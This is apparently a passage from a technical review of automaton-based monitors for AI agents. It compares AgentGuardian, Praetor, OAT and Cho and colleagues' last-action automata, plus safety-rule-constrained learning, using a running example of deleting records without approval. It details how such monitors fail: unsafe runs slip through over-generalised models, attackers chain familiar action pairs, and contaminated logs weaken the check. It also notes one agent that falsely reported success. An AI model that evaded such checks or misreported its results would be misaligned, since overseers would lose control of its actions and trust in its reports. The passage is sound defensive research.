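A perfect score on so few runs is weak evidence of how often the check refuses good ones. A check that refuses 24% of good runs in the long term would still accept 11 in a row about 5% of the time. Sharma and colleagues call the study preliminary and its bug synthetic. Their comparison with the agent's own reports of success is also hard to interpret. They give the accuracy of these reports as 82.2%, but no whole number of correct reports out of 25 produces that figure, and they count only one failure reported as a success and one success reported as a failure.

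The choice of failures also favoured the method, because removing an extension makes something disappear from the run and the method checks for missing states. The experiment had no category for runs that reached every essential state but also did harm.

### A harmful extra action

Suppose the record-deleting agent's training runs are *rad* and *rrad*, and each action leads to one recognisable screen ("record shown", "approved" or "deleted"). All three screens are essential, so the check passes *rdad*, in which the agent deletes a record without approval, then obtains approval and deletes another. The first deletion counts as a harmless extra, like a loading screen. The check would also pass a run in which the agent emailed the whole database to a stranger along the way.

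The check passes eight of the 120 possible runs of one to four actions. Six are safe, and two (*drad* and *rdad*) are unsafe. It refuses *ard*, a safe run in which approval comes before reading. In all, it refuses 12 of the 18 safe runs of these lengths that end in a deletion.

Adding *ard* to the training runs to fix this can make the model much worse. If "record shown" looks the same before and after approval, the merged graph then has an arrow from the start to "record shown" (from *rad*) and another from "record shown" to "deleted" (from *ard*). Together they form the path *rd*, which no training run took. Approval therefore no longer dominates deletion, even though all three runs contain approval.

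| Training runs | Essential states | *ard* (safe) | *rdad* (unsafe) | *rd* (unsafe) | *d* (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *rad*, *rrad* | record shown, approved, deleted | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| *rad*, *rrad*, *ard* | deleted | passes | passes | passes | passes |

If the record's page displayed its approval status, the two screens would be different states and approval would remain essential. Sharma and colleagues suggest that dominators could capture the approval gates in automated business processes, but this would depend on such details of the screen. Even then, the check would only confirm that approval took place before the final step. The argument that a model of allowed behaviour can be used to reject everything else doesn't apply to this method, which deliberately permits behaviour outside the model.

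### Refusing every unseen sequence

Other success-only models do reject unfamiliar actions. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) records an agent's tool calls during a staging phase, in which users make only legitimate requests. It then builds a graph with an arrow from one tool to another only if the second directly followed the first in at least one of these runs. During later use, it stops the agent or raises an alarm when a call departs from the recorded paths. This check would stop *rdad* at the first deletion if no staging run had gone straight from reading to deleting. The system also learns limits on each tool's inputs, such as the form of a file path.

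Abaev and colleagues tested the system on a research assistant and an IT support agent, with 60 staging runs for each. In total, it wrongly refused eight of 80 legitimate test runs and missed two of 20 violations. About half the wrong refusals involved unusually long inputs or processing times, and the rest involved workflows that the staging runs hadn't covered. In six more of the legitimate runs, the system flagged a mistake by the agent, such as an invented file name, so it intervened in 14 of the 80 overall. Some of the 20 violations were easy to spot, such as an email address with two @ signs.

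A model learned only from successful runs can still over-generalise its input limits. The system groups similar inputs, drafts text patterns from their shared beginnings and endings, and has a language model condense the drafts. For a tool that writes files, ten staging runs produced a pattern that matched any text, while 60 produced a much narrower one. Abaev and colleagues also print a pattern that they say restricts a file-reading tool to two folders. But the pattern's last alternative matches any path without spaces, so the tool can read text files in other folders too. The policy's field for forbidden patterns is empty. The system had no forbidden inputs to test against, so it could not detect that the pattern was too broad.

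Dang reports the most detailed figures on wrong refusals. Dang's system, Praetor, learns a finite automaton from harmless runs. Each state consists of the current tool and up to three tools called before it. Praetor blocks any call that has no matching transition in the automaton or has inputs outside the learned bounds.

| Condition | Harmless tasks that fail because of a block |
|---|---|
| 500 recorded runs, 400 of them for training | 2.0% |
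| 5,000 recorded runs | 0.2% |
| A fifth of the agent's tools replaced, model unchanged | 24.0% |
| After one update with 350 human-approved sequences | 3.8% |

The 2.0% figure comes from two failures in 100 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 7.0%. Dang estimates that the update would take an analyst 8.75 hours. The refusal rate therefore depends on how much the agent changes and how much work people put into keeping the model current.

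Praetor blocked all 3,000 multi-step attempts to steal data in three structured workflows. Across all attack types, 2.2% of attacks on these workflows succeeded. The figure rose to 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent, whose legitimate runs vary more.

The model allows attacks if its states include too few earlier calls, and causes harmless tasks to fail if they include too many. Dang built a set of attacks that begin with three harmless calls. All of these attacks succeeded with one earlier call in each state, 45% succeeded with two, and none succeeded with three. With four or five, the automaton had too few examples of each state, and the share of harmless tasks that failed rose to 3.2% and 7.1% respectively.

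Some rules depend on more than three earlier calls. Suppose the log often contains the safe runs *arrrrd* and *rrrrad*. After four reads in a row, the automaton is in the same state whether or not approval came before them. It can therefore combine the start of the second run with the end of the first and accept *rrrrd*, a deletion without approval.

### Locating the step that went wrong

Yeh and colleagues use successful runs for a different task. Given a run known to have failed, their method, OAT, looks for the steps that contributed to the failure. OAT uses one-class learning, in which all the training examples belong to one class (here, success) and the model measures how far new examples depart from it.

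OAT turns each step into a list of 64 numbers derived from the internal activations of a language model, Qwen3.5-27B. A small neural network learns how these numbers change over a successful run, treating the run as a continuous path. Given a failed run, the network reconstructs each step as it would look in a successful one. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the reconstructed step and the actual one. OAT flags steps that score above a threshold, set so that 80% of steps in held-out successful runs score below it.

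The data were 103 successful runs and, after exclusions, 88 failed runs from 203 tool-use tasks. Yeh and colleagues labelled the faulty steps in the failed runs by hand, but only for testing. OAT reached a precision of 0.44, a recall of 0.48 and an F1 of 0.44. GPT-5, prompted to find the faulty steps, reached an F1 of 0.18, below the 0.26 for picking one step at random. However, Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector that treats each step separately, reached 0.41, so modelling the order of the steps added little to F1.

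These scores don't show that OAT could separate good runs from bad ones. By design, it flags about one in five steps even in successful runs like those it learned from. Successful runs averaged about seven steps, so if the flags were independent, roughly four in five such runs would contain at least one flagged step. Yeh and colleagues also caution that an anomaly isn't necessarily what caused a failure, and that the cause may not look unusual. For example, skipping approval would look normal if an agent did it routinely.

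### An unsafe run among the successes

All these methods need someone to confirm that the training runs were acceptable, and success at the task doesn't guarantee that. Yeh and colleagues count a run as successful if its result meets all the benchmark's criteria, regardless of how the agent produced it, so *rd* could count as a success. The agent's own report isn't reliable either, since the agent in the VS Code experiment reported success on a run that had failed.

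Adding a single run, *rd*, to the passing runs *rad* and *rrad* gives the merged graph a path to deletion that avoids approval. Approval becomes optional, and the check accepts *rd* from then on. More good runs wouldn't help, because a dominator has to lie on every path. In AgentGuardian's graph, one such run likewise adds an arrow from reading to deleting. OAT should be less sensitive to a single bad run, because it minimises the average error over all its training runs, but it would still learn a common mistake as normal behaviour.

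Filtering out rare behaviour offers some protection. Abaev and colleagues suggest leaving out rare inputs or having staff review them, and Praetor discards states with fewer than three recorded onward transitions. Such a filter may remove a one-off violation, but it will leave in frequent ones, such as an agent often skipping approval. It will also remove rare legitimate behaviour, which the model will then reject.

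Dang assumes that people have verified the training runs, and Praetor's guarantees do not cover attackers who manipulate the agent during recording. He recommends recording the runs in an isolated test environment with curated prompts. This keeps attackers out, but the runs cover only the requests the engineers thought of, so real users may have more requests refused.

Even one run labelled unsafe would help expose a contaminated model. If engineers know that *rd* is unsafe, they can run the finished check on it and see that it wrongly passes. Sharma and colleagues list learning from negative examples as future work, and suggest using them to find where failing runs diverge from passing ones.

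## One automaton from twelve collections of language-model agent runs

Methods that learn only from successful runs need someone to sort the log first. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, skip this step and learn a finite automaton from every run in the log, including the failed ones. They call all these runs "positive examples" because each one happened, whereas a positive trace is usually one that the model should accept. An unsafe run in the log can therefore widen what the automaton accepts. Cho and colleagues use labels afterwards, to train a classifier that predicts failure from statistics about a run's path through the automaton.

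Cho and colleagues used twelve public datasets of 184 to 8,337 runs each, in which agents fix software, browse websites, operate desktops and phones, or serve customers. Nine of the datasets have usable outcome labels. In eight, a negative label means only that the agent failed its task. The ninth, ATBench, is a benchmark of safe and unsafe runs.

### Merging states by their last action

The abstraction is a fixed set of rules that turns each message into a symbol. If a message calls a tool, the symbol is the tool's name, without arguments such as record numbers. If it contains code, the symbol is a category for the first command, such as "search" or "edit". For most other messages, the symbol combines the sender and the content type, such as "text from the user". This leaves 6 to 42 symbols per dataset. In SWE-agent, a collection of 2,000 coding runs, the rules sort 175 different commands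 into seven categories.

The automaton then takes three steps to build:

1. Build a prefix tree from all the runs.
2. Merge all states that the same action leads to. For example, every state that follows a deletion becomes a single state, whatever happened before the deletion.
3. Remove every transition that occurred only once in the whole log, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The resulting automaton has one state for each action plus a start state, so 42 actions give 43 states. RPNI checks each merge against the rejected runs, but this procedure merges states by a fixed rule, regardless of how the runs are labelled.

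Process miners call this structure a directly-follows graph. AgentGuardian also builds one from tool calls. *Revisiting the Alpha Algorithm To Enable Real-Life Process Discovery Applications* (2023) defines the graph with an end node, which records the activities that runs ended on. The automaton of Cho and colleagues has no end node and all its states are accepting, so it accepts any run that breaks off early, such as one in which a coding agent never submits its work.

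### Three safe runs that let in an unsafe one

Suppose the log of the record-deleting agent contains the safe runs *ad*, *rad* and *ard*, each several times, so the third step removes nothing. The automaton has four states: the start, *a*, *r* and *d*. As in the merged graph of screenshots, *rad* and *ard* together create the path *rd*. Each state records only the last action, so the read before approval in *rad* and the read after approval in *ard* lead to the same state.

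With this log, the automaton accepts only one unsafe run, *rd*. Adding more safe runs to the log makes it accept more unsafe ones. The table shows how many of the 120 possible runs of one to four actions the automaton accepts.

| Runs in the log, each several times | Safe runs accepted (of 62) | Unsafe runs accepted (of 58) |
|---|---|---|
| *ad*, *rad* | 5 | 0 |
| *ad*, *rad*, *ard* | 13 | 1 |
| *ad*, *rad*, *ard*, *rrad* | 25 | 3 |
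| all 62 safe runs | 62 | 18 |

In the last row, the automaton accepts every run that does not start with a deletion. No log can produce a better one, because no automaton of this kind can express the approval rule. Accepting *ard* requires an arrow from *r* to *d*, and accepting *rad* requires an arrow from the start to *r*. With both arrows, the automaton also accepts *rd*, which breaks the rule.

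This restriction also makes learning easy. Three actions allow 12 possible arrows and therefore only 4,096 possible automata. Positive examples are enough to identify any language in a finite collection, so Gold's theorem is no obstacle here, but this collection doesn't include the approval rule.

A recorded unsafe run doesn't help either. If *rd* occurs twice, those two runs are enough to produce the arrow from *r* to *d*. If it occurs once and no other run contains a deletion straight after a read, the third step removes the arrow, as it would for a rare legitimate transition.

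The loss affects any analysis that starts from a table of how often each action directly follows another. Suppose one log contains the runs *ard* and *ra*, both safe, and another contains *rd* and *ara*. In both logs, one run starts with *a* and the other with *r*, and one run ends with *a* and the other with *d*. Each log also contains the pairs *ar*, *ra* and *rd* exactly once. The two tables are therefore identical, yet only the second log contains an unapproved deletion. *Resolution limits for process comparison from event data* (2026) works out in general which differences between logs such a table erases. The loss grows factorially with the number of distinct activities in the runs, and repeated activities add to it.

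The last action predicts most of what an agent does next, which supports the method. On SWE-agent, the average uncertainty about the next action is 2.16 bits without context, 1.06 bits given the previous action, and 0.80 bits given the previous two. On SWE-smith, another coding dataset, the figures are 1.98, 0.63 and 0.55. But these are averages over all steps, so if one deletion in ten thousand lacks approval, a model that leaves out approval will score almost as well as one that includes it.

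### How many runs the automaton needs

Cho and colleagues prove a bound on how many runs it takes to find every transition. Suppose the full automaton has *r* transitions (here *r* is a number, not a read), each of which appears in a run with probability at least *p*, and the runs are independent. The chance that *N* runs all miss a particular transition is at most (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is at most e^(−*Np*). The chance that they miss any of the *r* transitions is then at most *r* · e^(−*Np*). To keep this below a chosen failure probability δ, it is enough that

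*N* ≥ (1/*p*) ln(*r*/δ).

For SWE-agent, with 51 transitions, *p* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 693 runs. Real runs aren't fully independent, and Cho and colleagues found that this raises the number needed by about 11% on average. The true requirement is also somewhat higher because in the proof a transition counts as learned after a single appearance, although the third step may then remove it. Learning a transition that occurs in only one run in ten thousand would take about 69,000 runs.

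This bound concerns convergence to the automaton of everything the agent does. That convergence is partly unwelcome for someone who wants a guard, because with a longer log, the automaton is more certain to include every mistake the agent repeats.

### Small by construction

The automata for the twelve datasets have 7 to 43 states. Cho and colleagues learned each automaton from 80% of the runs in its dataset and replayed the other 20% on it. Replay fitness, the share of a run's actions that the automaton can follow, averaged at least 0.997 on every dataset. Fitness can be high even when runs differ, because the automaton checks only pairs of consecutive actions. On SWE-agent, 82% of runs have a sequence of actions that no other run has, but the pairs in those sequences also occur in other runs.

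The automaton's small size is weaker evidence about agents than it may seem, because the abstraction fixes the number of states at the number of actions plus one. For the same reason, the state count was identical on five random splits of the data, which the conference abstract of *Automata from Agent Traces* presents as "zero structural variance". Cho and colleagues also fitted a hidden Markov model, a probabilistic model with unobserved states, and set its number of states to match their automaton. They nevertheless write that it "independently confirms the same structure" on the datasets with few actions.

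The abstract also calls the automaton "provably minimal", a claim that the later paper withdraws. A web article that Cho and colleagues published in June 2026, also called *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), explains the earlier reasoning. It describes merging two states only if exactly the same continuations are possible from both. This gives the smallest deterministic automaton for the recorded runs and their beginnings. It leaves the set of accepted runs unchanged, so it never over-generalises and could not let in *rd*. But because the recorded runs are finite in number, the resulting automaton has no loops. The automata with 7 to 43 states do have loops, and the later paper correctly describes them as the product of merging by last action.

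The comparison with older methods needs similar care. These are the results on SWE-agent:

| Method | States | Held-out fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Merging by last action | 25 | 0.999 |
| EDSM | 1 | 1.000 |
| Alergia | 35 | 0.999 |
| k-Tails (*k* = 2) | 333 | 0.971 |
| RPNI | 59,510 | 0.646 |

Alergia merges states whose next actions have statistically similar frequencies, and k-Tails merges states that allow the same next *k* actions. Both are designed to learn without rejected runs. EDSM is not designed for this, and it produced a single state that accepts everything on every dataset for which Cho and colleagues report its results. This is expected if no label can contradict a merge.

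RPNI should have collapsed too, as it did on the small log without negative traces. Cho and colleagues instead report hundreds to tens of thousands of states, and say that RPNI "cannot safely merge states" without negatives. They used their own implementation and stopped it after 120 seconds on most datasets, but the time limit can't fully explain the result, since the implementation finished on the web-browsing dataset WebArena and still left 382 states. The June article gives the size of SWE-agent's prefix tree before any merging as 59,510, the same number the table lists for RPNI. The advertised 2,380-fold compression is therefore measured against the unmerged tree.

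None of the baselines received failure labels, so the results don't show how well RPNI or EDSM would perform with negative traces. Task failures would make poor negatives anyway. On SWE-agent, the successful runs followed 275 distinct action sequences and the failed runs followed 1,496. Because 41 sequences occurred in both groups, RPNI could not use these labels.

### Scrambled runs and deleted steps

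An automaton with perfect fitness may accept everything, as EDSM's did, so Cho and colleagues also tested what their automata reject. On seven datasets, the automata rejected every randomly generated run and at least 99.9% of real runs whose actions had been shuffled.

This is an easy test. On SWE-agent, the automaton allows only 51 of the 600 combinations of state and next action, so a long random run almost certainly contains a forbidden one. A harder test used real runs with one small change each, and the table shows how many of these the automata rejected.

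| Change to the run | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one action | 61% | 98% | 85% |
| Substitute another action | 77% | 100% | 86% |
| Shuffle the last 30% | 68% | 100% | 94% |
| Insert an action | 90% | 100% | 96% |
| Swap two neighbouring actions | 93% | 100% | 97% |

On average, the automata caught deletions slightly less often than other changes, though on three of the datasets they caught substitutions less often. Deletions also matter most for the approval rule, because an agent that skips approval produces a safe run with one step missing. The automaton rejects such a run only if the actions on either side of the missing step never occurred next to each other in the log. For example, it rejects *rd* when the log contains *ad* and *rad*, but accepts it once *ard* is added.

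The lowest rate, 61%, comes from the telecom part of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Cho and colleagues say the rates on tau2-bench are low because shortened runs are more likely to remain valid beginnings of other runs. For instance, an automaton without end states always accepts the run left after deleting the last action.

The tests measure how strict the automaton is, which doesn't show that it is right, because nobody checked whether the altered runs were unacceptable. For example, removing a redundant read from *rrad* gives *rad*, which a good model should accept. Cho and colleagues acknowledge the opposite weakness, that an attacker can get a harmful run past the automaton by using only familiar pairs of actions.

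### Predicting failure

Replay fitness alone distinguishes failed runs from successful ones no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50), because the automaton was learned from both kinds of run and can replay both. Cho and colleagues instead compute a set of features for each run and train a classifier on runs labelled as successes and failures.

Some features describe what happened at each state: how often the run visited it, how long the messages were and how often errors occurred. Others measure how unusual the run's transitions were. If *C*(*q*, *x*) is the number of times action *x* followed state *q* in the training runs, *C*(*q*) is the total for all actions, and there are *m* possible actions, the estimated probability of *x* is

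*P*(*x* | *q*) = (*C*(*q*, *x*) + 1) / (*C*(*q*) + *m*).

The surprise of a step, in bits, is −log₂ *P*(*x* | *q*). Suppose that in the training runs of the record-deleting agent, approval followed a read 94 times and deletion followed a read three times. Deletion after a read then has a probability of 4/100 and a surprise of 4.6 bits, while approval has a probability of 95/100 and a surprise of 0.07 bits. So *rd* stands out even if the automaton accepts it. But the safe deletion in *ard* also gets 4.6 bits.

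The classifier, a set of 200 small decision trees, reached these results on held-out runs:

| Dataset | Runs | States | Replay fitness | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | 1,824 | 43 | 1.000 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | 8,337 | 25 | 1.000 | 0.903 |
| ATBench (safety labels) | 1,000 | 15 | 1.000 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | 5,000 | 25 | 1.000 | 0.890 |
| tau2-bench airline | 800 | 18 | 1.000 | 0.864 |
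| SWE-agent | 2,000 | 25 | 0.999 | 0.799 |
| tau2-bench retail | 1,824 | 19 | 1.000 | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | 2,166 | 27 | 0.997 | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | 500 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.703 |

These rankings are good, but it is less clear how much the automaton contributes to them. Each state stands for one action, so the number of visits to a state is the number of times the agent took that action, which one can count without an automaton. On SWE-agent, a simpler classifier using only counts of actions and action pairs, plus a few statistics such as run length, reached 0.793. With the per-state features, which also draw on message content, it reached 0.813.

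The safety result on ATBench raises the same question. Cho and colleagues report that a classifier using only action counts reaches 0.553 there, hardly better than chance. This suggests that most of the 0.894 comes from message lengths, error rates, surprise or the more flexible classifier. The test set has only about 200 runs, and repeated cross-validation on the training runs gave a lower average of 0.864. Still, the two figures show that labelled unsafe runs can be useful even if the automaton accepts all of them.

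Some signals are easy to interpret. On SWE-agent, 94.8% of successful runs reach the point of submitting a solution, compared with 55.7% of failed runs. Cho and colleagues also stress that successful runs visit only 9 of the 25 states while failed runs visit all 25, but there are about five times as many failed runs, so one would expect them to cover more states. All 16 states found only in failed runs correspond to rare quirks in how the abstraction parsed the tools' output.

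The features outperformed those of a reimplementation of ProbGuard, a probabilistic safety monitor, by an average of 0.18 AUROC over five datasets. However, the reimplementation lacked the hand-written safety predicates that ProbGuard normally relies on.

### Using labels to compare and group states

Cho and colleagues also describe a label-aware variant, which they call a discriminative quotient. Their procedure keeps the states of the last-action merge and uses the labels only to score them, although the name suggests that labels decide which states merge.

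For each state *q*, the method estimates one distribution of next actions from successful runs, *P*⁺, and one from failed runs, *P*⁻. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, the sum over all actions *x* of *P*⁺(*x* | *q*) · log(*P*⁺(*x* | *q*) / *P*⁻(*x* | *q*)). The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and large if they differ greatly. On ATBench it averages 0.020. With natural logarithms, a state has about this divergence if safe runs split 55 to 45 between two actions and unsafe runs split 45 to 55.

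Even such small differences can add up over a run. Cho and colleagues gave a simple classifier the length and variety of each run, then added statistics based on the labelled distributions. AUROC rose by 0.06 to 0.15 on five of the nine datasets and hardly changed on the other four, including SWE-agent. It rose from 0.555 to 0.703 on ATBench and from 0.625 to 0.777 on tau2-bench airline.

A second variant does use labels to merge. It groups actions by how they relate to each other and to the outcome, then combines those groups into larger ones. On ATBench, it sorts 14 actions into six groups and those into three phases. Compared with action counts alone, AUROC rose by 0.044 on average over eight datasets, with the largest gain on ATBench, from 0.553 to 0.696. But coarser groups can only make the automaton accept more runs. If reading and approval ended up in the same group, the automaton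 could no longer distinguish *rd* from *ad*.

Neither variant would stop *rd*, because both start from states that don't distinguish reads before approval from reads after it. To stop *rd*, the learner would have to split the state *r* in two along that line. RPNI would keep the two states apart if *ard* were accepted and *rd* rejected, because deletion is acceptable only after an approved read.

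Cho and colleagues ran one direct comparison between learning from all runs and learning only from successes. They gave GPT-4.1-mini a description of each automaton and asked it to predict the agent's next action on tau2-bench retail. Across 1,095 cases, its accuracy was 52.2% with the automaton learned from all runs and 50.3% with the one learned from successes. The gap is small, and the test runs include failures, which favours the first automaton. Accuracy rose much more, to 65.1%, when the prompt gave a short list of likely next actions and continuations instead of the whole automaton.

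### A monitor that stops failing runs

Cho and colleagues built a monitor from simple rules to stop failing runs early. The main rule raises an alarm when a run's cycle rate, a measure of how much the agent loops, exceeds 0.778. Other rules are based on how many different states the run has visited and whether it is stuck in one of them.

On SWE-agent, the monitor had a precision of 85.9%, a recall of 95.5% and an F1 of 0.904. Flagging every run gives a higher F1, 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs fail. In 1,000 such runs, 843 would fail and 157 would succeed. At that precision and recall, the monitor would stop about 805 of the failing runs and about 132, or roughly 84%, of the runs that would otherwise succeed.

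Cho and colleagues respond that F1 is the wrong measure when most runs fail, and that the monitor's purpose is to show when to stop. The monitor raises its alarm after 32% of a run on average, which saves much of the computation in a failing run. They also report that its ranking of runs has an AUROC of 0.66 a quarter of the way through. This is better than chance, but it doesn't change the number of good runs lost at the chosen threshold.

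A stricter threshold of 0.957 gave no false alarms on SWE-agent and caught 11.3% of failures. It could be useful for stopping runs that are likely to fail. However, the test set contained only about 63 successes, so the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%.

The rules were less useful on other datasets. On tau2-bench retail, runs that the monitor flagged failed slightly less often than the average run, and on SWE-smith they failed exactly as often. The link between looping and failure also depends on the task. Failed runs loop about twice as much as successful ones on SWE-agent, but successful runs loop more on WebArena.

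None of these rules detects harm. An agent that reads a record and deletes it without approval finishes in two steps and never loops.

### Changing the language model

The tau2-bench data contain runs by four language models on the same tasks: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all released in the first half of 2025. An automaton built from all four models' runs replays each model's held-out runs with a fitness of 1.000. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape an agent's behaviour more than the model does.

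The pooled automaton is weak evidence that the models use the same transitions, because it was built from runs by every model it was tested on. Building the automaton from one model's runs and replaying another's is a better test. Fitness then averages 0.962 on the airline tasks, 0.972 on retail and 0.990 on telecom. The models do mostly use the same transitions, but a guard that blocked every transition missing from the automaton would interrupt some runs after a change of model.

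Failure prediction transfers less well between models. Classifiers trained and tested on runs from the same model have an average AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.786 when the test runs come from a different model. The average drop is largest on the airline tasks, from 0.926 to 0.773. On the retail tasks, the AUROC for the worst pair of models is 0.54.

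## Supplying a prohibition while a robot's task is learned

An engineer who already knows that deletion requires approval can write that rule down instead of learning it from logs. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) learn a robot's task from successful demonstrations, which are positive traces, and use a written safety rule in place of negative traces.

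The robot uses the learned automaton to plan, looking for a low-cost route that the automaton accepts and that resembles what the demonstrator preferred. If the automaton mistakenly accepts an unsafe run, the robot may choose that run as its plan. The same mistake in a monitor does harm only if an agent happens to attempt the run.

### One rule, infinitely many negative traces

The rule "no deletion before some approval" forbids *d*, *rd*, *rrd* and so on, along with every continuation of these runs. No log can contain all of them, but the rule covers them all. It also rules out the trivial model that accepts everything.

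To make rules precise, Watanabe and colleagues write them in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Each step of a trace lists the predicates that are true at that moment, such as "water" when the robot is standing in water. The formula X*p* ("next") holds at a step if *p* holds at the following step. The formula G*p* ("globally", or "always") holds if *p* holds at this step and at every later one. For an underwater robot, the rule "always leave a coral reef within one step" becomes

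G(coral → X ¬coral),

where → means "implies" and ¬ means "not".

The method accepts only safety formulas. *Exact Finite-State Machine Identification from Scenarios and Temporal Properties* (2016) defines these as formulas for which every violating trace has a finite beginning after which all continuations also violate the formula. "Never delete without approval" is a safety formula, but "eventually delete the record" isn't, because an agent that hasn't deleted the record yet may still do so. Watanabe and colleagues enforce this restriction through the grammar of their formulas, which allows "and", "or", "next" and "always", but allows "not" only directly before a predicate. This rules out "eventually", which would need a "not" in front of an "always".

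The grammar also lacks a way to write "until". Damas, Lambeau and van Lamsweerde (2006), in *Scenarios, Goals, and State Machines*, have an operator for "unless", which would express the approval rule directly. With only "always" and "next", the trace needs an extra predicate, *approved*, which becomes true when the agent obtains approval. The rule is then

¬*d* ∧ G(¬*approved* → X ¬*d*),

where ∧ means "and". The first action must not be a deletion, and whenever no approval is in force, the next action must not be one either.

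A program converts the formula into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the forbidden runs. It then swaps the accepting and rejecting states and simplifies the result to get the safety automaton, which accepts exactly the runs that break no prohibition. For the approval rule, the safety automaton has two states, "no approval yet" and "approved", both accepting. The first has no arrow for *d*.

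### Removing forbidden runs after learning

The simpler of the two methods that Watanabe and colleagues describe does not use the rule at first. It builds a prefix tree from the demonstrations, counts how many of them pass through each state, and merges states by a statistical criterion. It then converts the counts to probabilities. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities along its path and the probability of stopping at its last state. The automaton accepts every run with a probability above zero.

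These probabilities represent the demonstrator's preferences. In one experiment, a robot arm learned to build an arch from nine demonstrations, one of which took three times as many actions as the fastest. A clumsy demonstration like this still counts as a positive trace, but it is rare. The arm learned the task and carried it out in the way the demonstrator most preferred.

The method then intersects the learned automaton with the safety automaton. Each state of the combined automaton pairs a state from one with a state from the other, and has an arrow for an action only if both of those states do. The combined automaton therefore allows no forbidden run, however poor the learned automaton is.

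Given only the accepted runs *ad* and *rad*, RPNI learned an automaton that accepts every run. Intersecting it with the safety automaton gives the safety automaton back. The result accepts all 62 safe runs of up to four actions and none of the 58 unsafe ones, but the demonstrations contributed nothing to it, so an engineer could have skipped the learning step and used the written rule as a monitor.

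Intersection can also leave the probabilities wrong. Suppose the demonstrator reads with probability 1/2 at each step before approval, and otherwise obtains approval, deletes the record and stops. On average, a run contains one read, one approval and one deletion. If merging joins the states before and after approval, the learned model gives each action probability 1/3 at every step until a deletion ends the run.

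Intersection splits the merged state back into two. Before approval, it removes the arrow for deletion and rescales the other two to 1/2 each, which is correct. But after approval, the probability of deletion remains 1/3 when it should be 1, because intersection cannot recover the separate frequencies that the merge averaged. The run *ad* therefore gets a probability of 1/6 instead of 1/2.

Watanabe and colleagues say the errors arise because removing unsafe runs corrupts the probabilities. In this example, the removal corrects part of an error that the merge caused. In an earlier version of the work, *Probabilistic Specification Learning for Planning with Safety Constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2021), the intersected automata had more accurate probabilities than automata learned without any rule, which is consistent with such a correction.

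### Merging only states that the rule treats alike

The other method applies the rule during learning. It runs each prefix in the prefix tree through the safety automaton and labels the corresponding tree state with the safety state that the prefix reaches. Two tree states may merge only if they have the same label. An ordinary merging algorithm decides which of the permitted merges to make.

With *ad* and *rad* as the only runs and "no deletion before some approval" as the rule, RPNI proceeds as follows:

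1. It cannot merge *a* into the start, because one is labelled "approved" and the other "no approval yet".
2. It merges *r* into the start. Folding then joins *ra* with *a* and *rad* with *ad*, and in both cases the labels match.
3. It cannot merge *ad* into the start, but it can merge *ad* into *a*, because both are labelled "approved".

The final automaton accepts r\*ad\*, where a star means "any number, including none". An engineer could get the same model by forbidding merges between approved and unapproved states, but here the ban follows from the rule.

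The model accepts *add*, in which the agent deletes twice after one approval. So far in this example, one approval has covered every later deletion. If the supervisor in fact expects to approve each deletion separately, the rule becomes "each deletion needs its own approval". Its safety automaton has the states "no unused approval" and "unused approval", and a deletion leads from "unused approval" back to "no unused approval". The states *ad* and start now have the same label, so they merge, and the model accepts any sequence of *r* and *ad*. RPNI learned the same model earlier from *ad*, *rad* and the negative trace *d*.

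| Written rule | Method | What the model accepts | Runs accepted (of 120) | Of these, runs with a deletion that lacks its own approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some approval first | Intersection | everything the rule allows | 62 | 8 |
| Some approval first | Constrained merging | r\*ad\* | 10 | 3 |
| Own approval each time | Intersection | everything the rule allows | 54 | 0 |
| Own approval each time | Constrained merging | any mix of *r* and *ad* | 11 | 0 |

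Constrained merging stays much closer to the demonstrations. It also under-generalises. With either rule it rejects *ard*, which both rules allow.

### Why constrained merging cannot accept a forbidden run

The proof follows a run through the learned model and the safety automaton side by side. At the start, the label of the model's state matches the state of the safety automaton. Suppose they still match after several actions, and the model has an arrow for the next action. That arrow comes from a demonstration that contains the same action from a state with the same label. The demonstration satisfied the rule, so the safety automaton also has an arrow for this action. The automaton's arrow leads to the safety state that labels the model's next state, so the two still match.

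The safety automaton can therefore follow every run of the model to its end. Since all the automaton's states are accepting, it accepts every run that the model accepts. Such a matching is a simulation relation.

Merging two states with the same label preserves the matching, because the merged state keeps that label. If both states had an arrow for the same action, the destinations also share a label, because the safety automaton is deterministic, so folding them together preserves the matching too. The guarantee holds for any merging algorithm, however aggressively it merges.

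The proof assumes that no demonstration breaks the rule. If *rd* is among the demonstrations, the safety automaton has no arrow for the deletion, the tree's state gets no label, and the proof fails. Intersection doesn't need this assumption, because it removes *rd* at the end. The assumption is natural for robots, whose demonstrations "typically consist only of valid trajectories" (*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, 2024). It is less reliable for a log of AI agent runs sorted by task success, where *rd* may count as a success.

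An engineer can easily check the assumption by running every demonstration through the safety automaton before learning begins. If one fails, either the demonstration or the rule is wrong, and a person has to decide which. The tool by Damas and colleagues reports such conflicts automatically when a user adds a rule.

The restriction on merges is sometimes stricter than safety requires. Suppose the accepted runs are *r* (read) and *ar* (approve, then read). Merging the state after *a* with the start state gives a model that accepts any number of approvals followed by a read. This model never deletes anything, but the method doesn't allow the merge because the two states have different labels. Merging under safety formulas also doesn't always find the smallest automaton. *Exact Finite-State Machine Identification from Scenarios and Temporal Properties* reports that, in a test on 100 random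 five-state machines, a state-merging method missed the smallest automaton in 12 cases, although it was much faster than exact search.

### Five demonstrations at a charging station

Watanabe and colleagues tested both methods on a grid of coloured squares taken from *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017). A robot has to reach a charging station. It must never enter lava, and if it gets wet, it must dry off on a carpet before it charges. The learner received five demonstrations, recorded as the type of square at each step.

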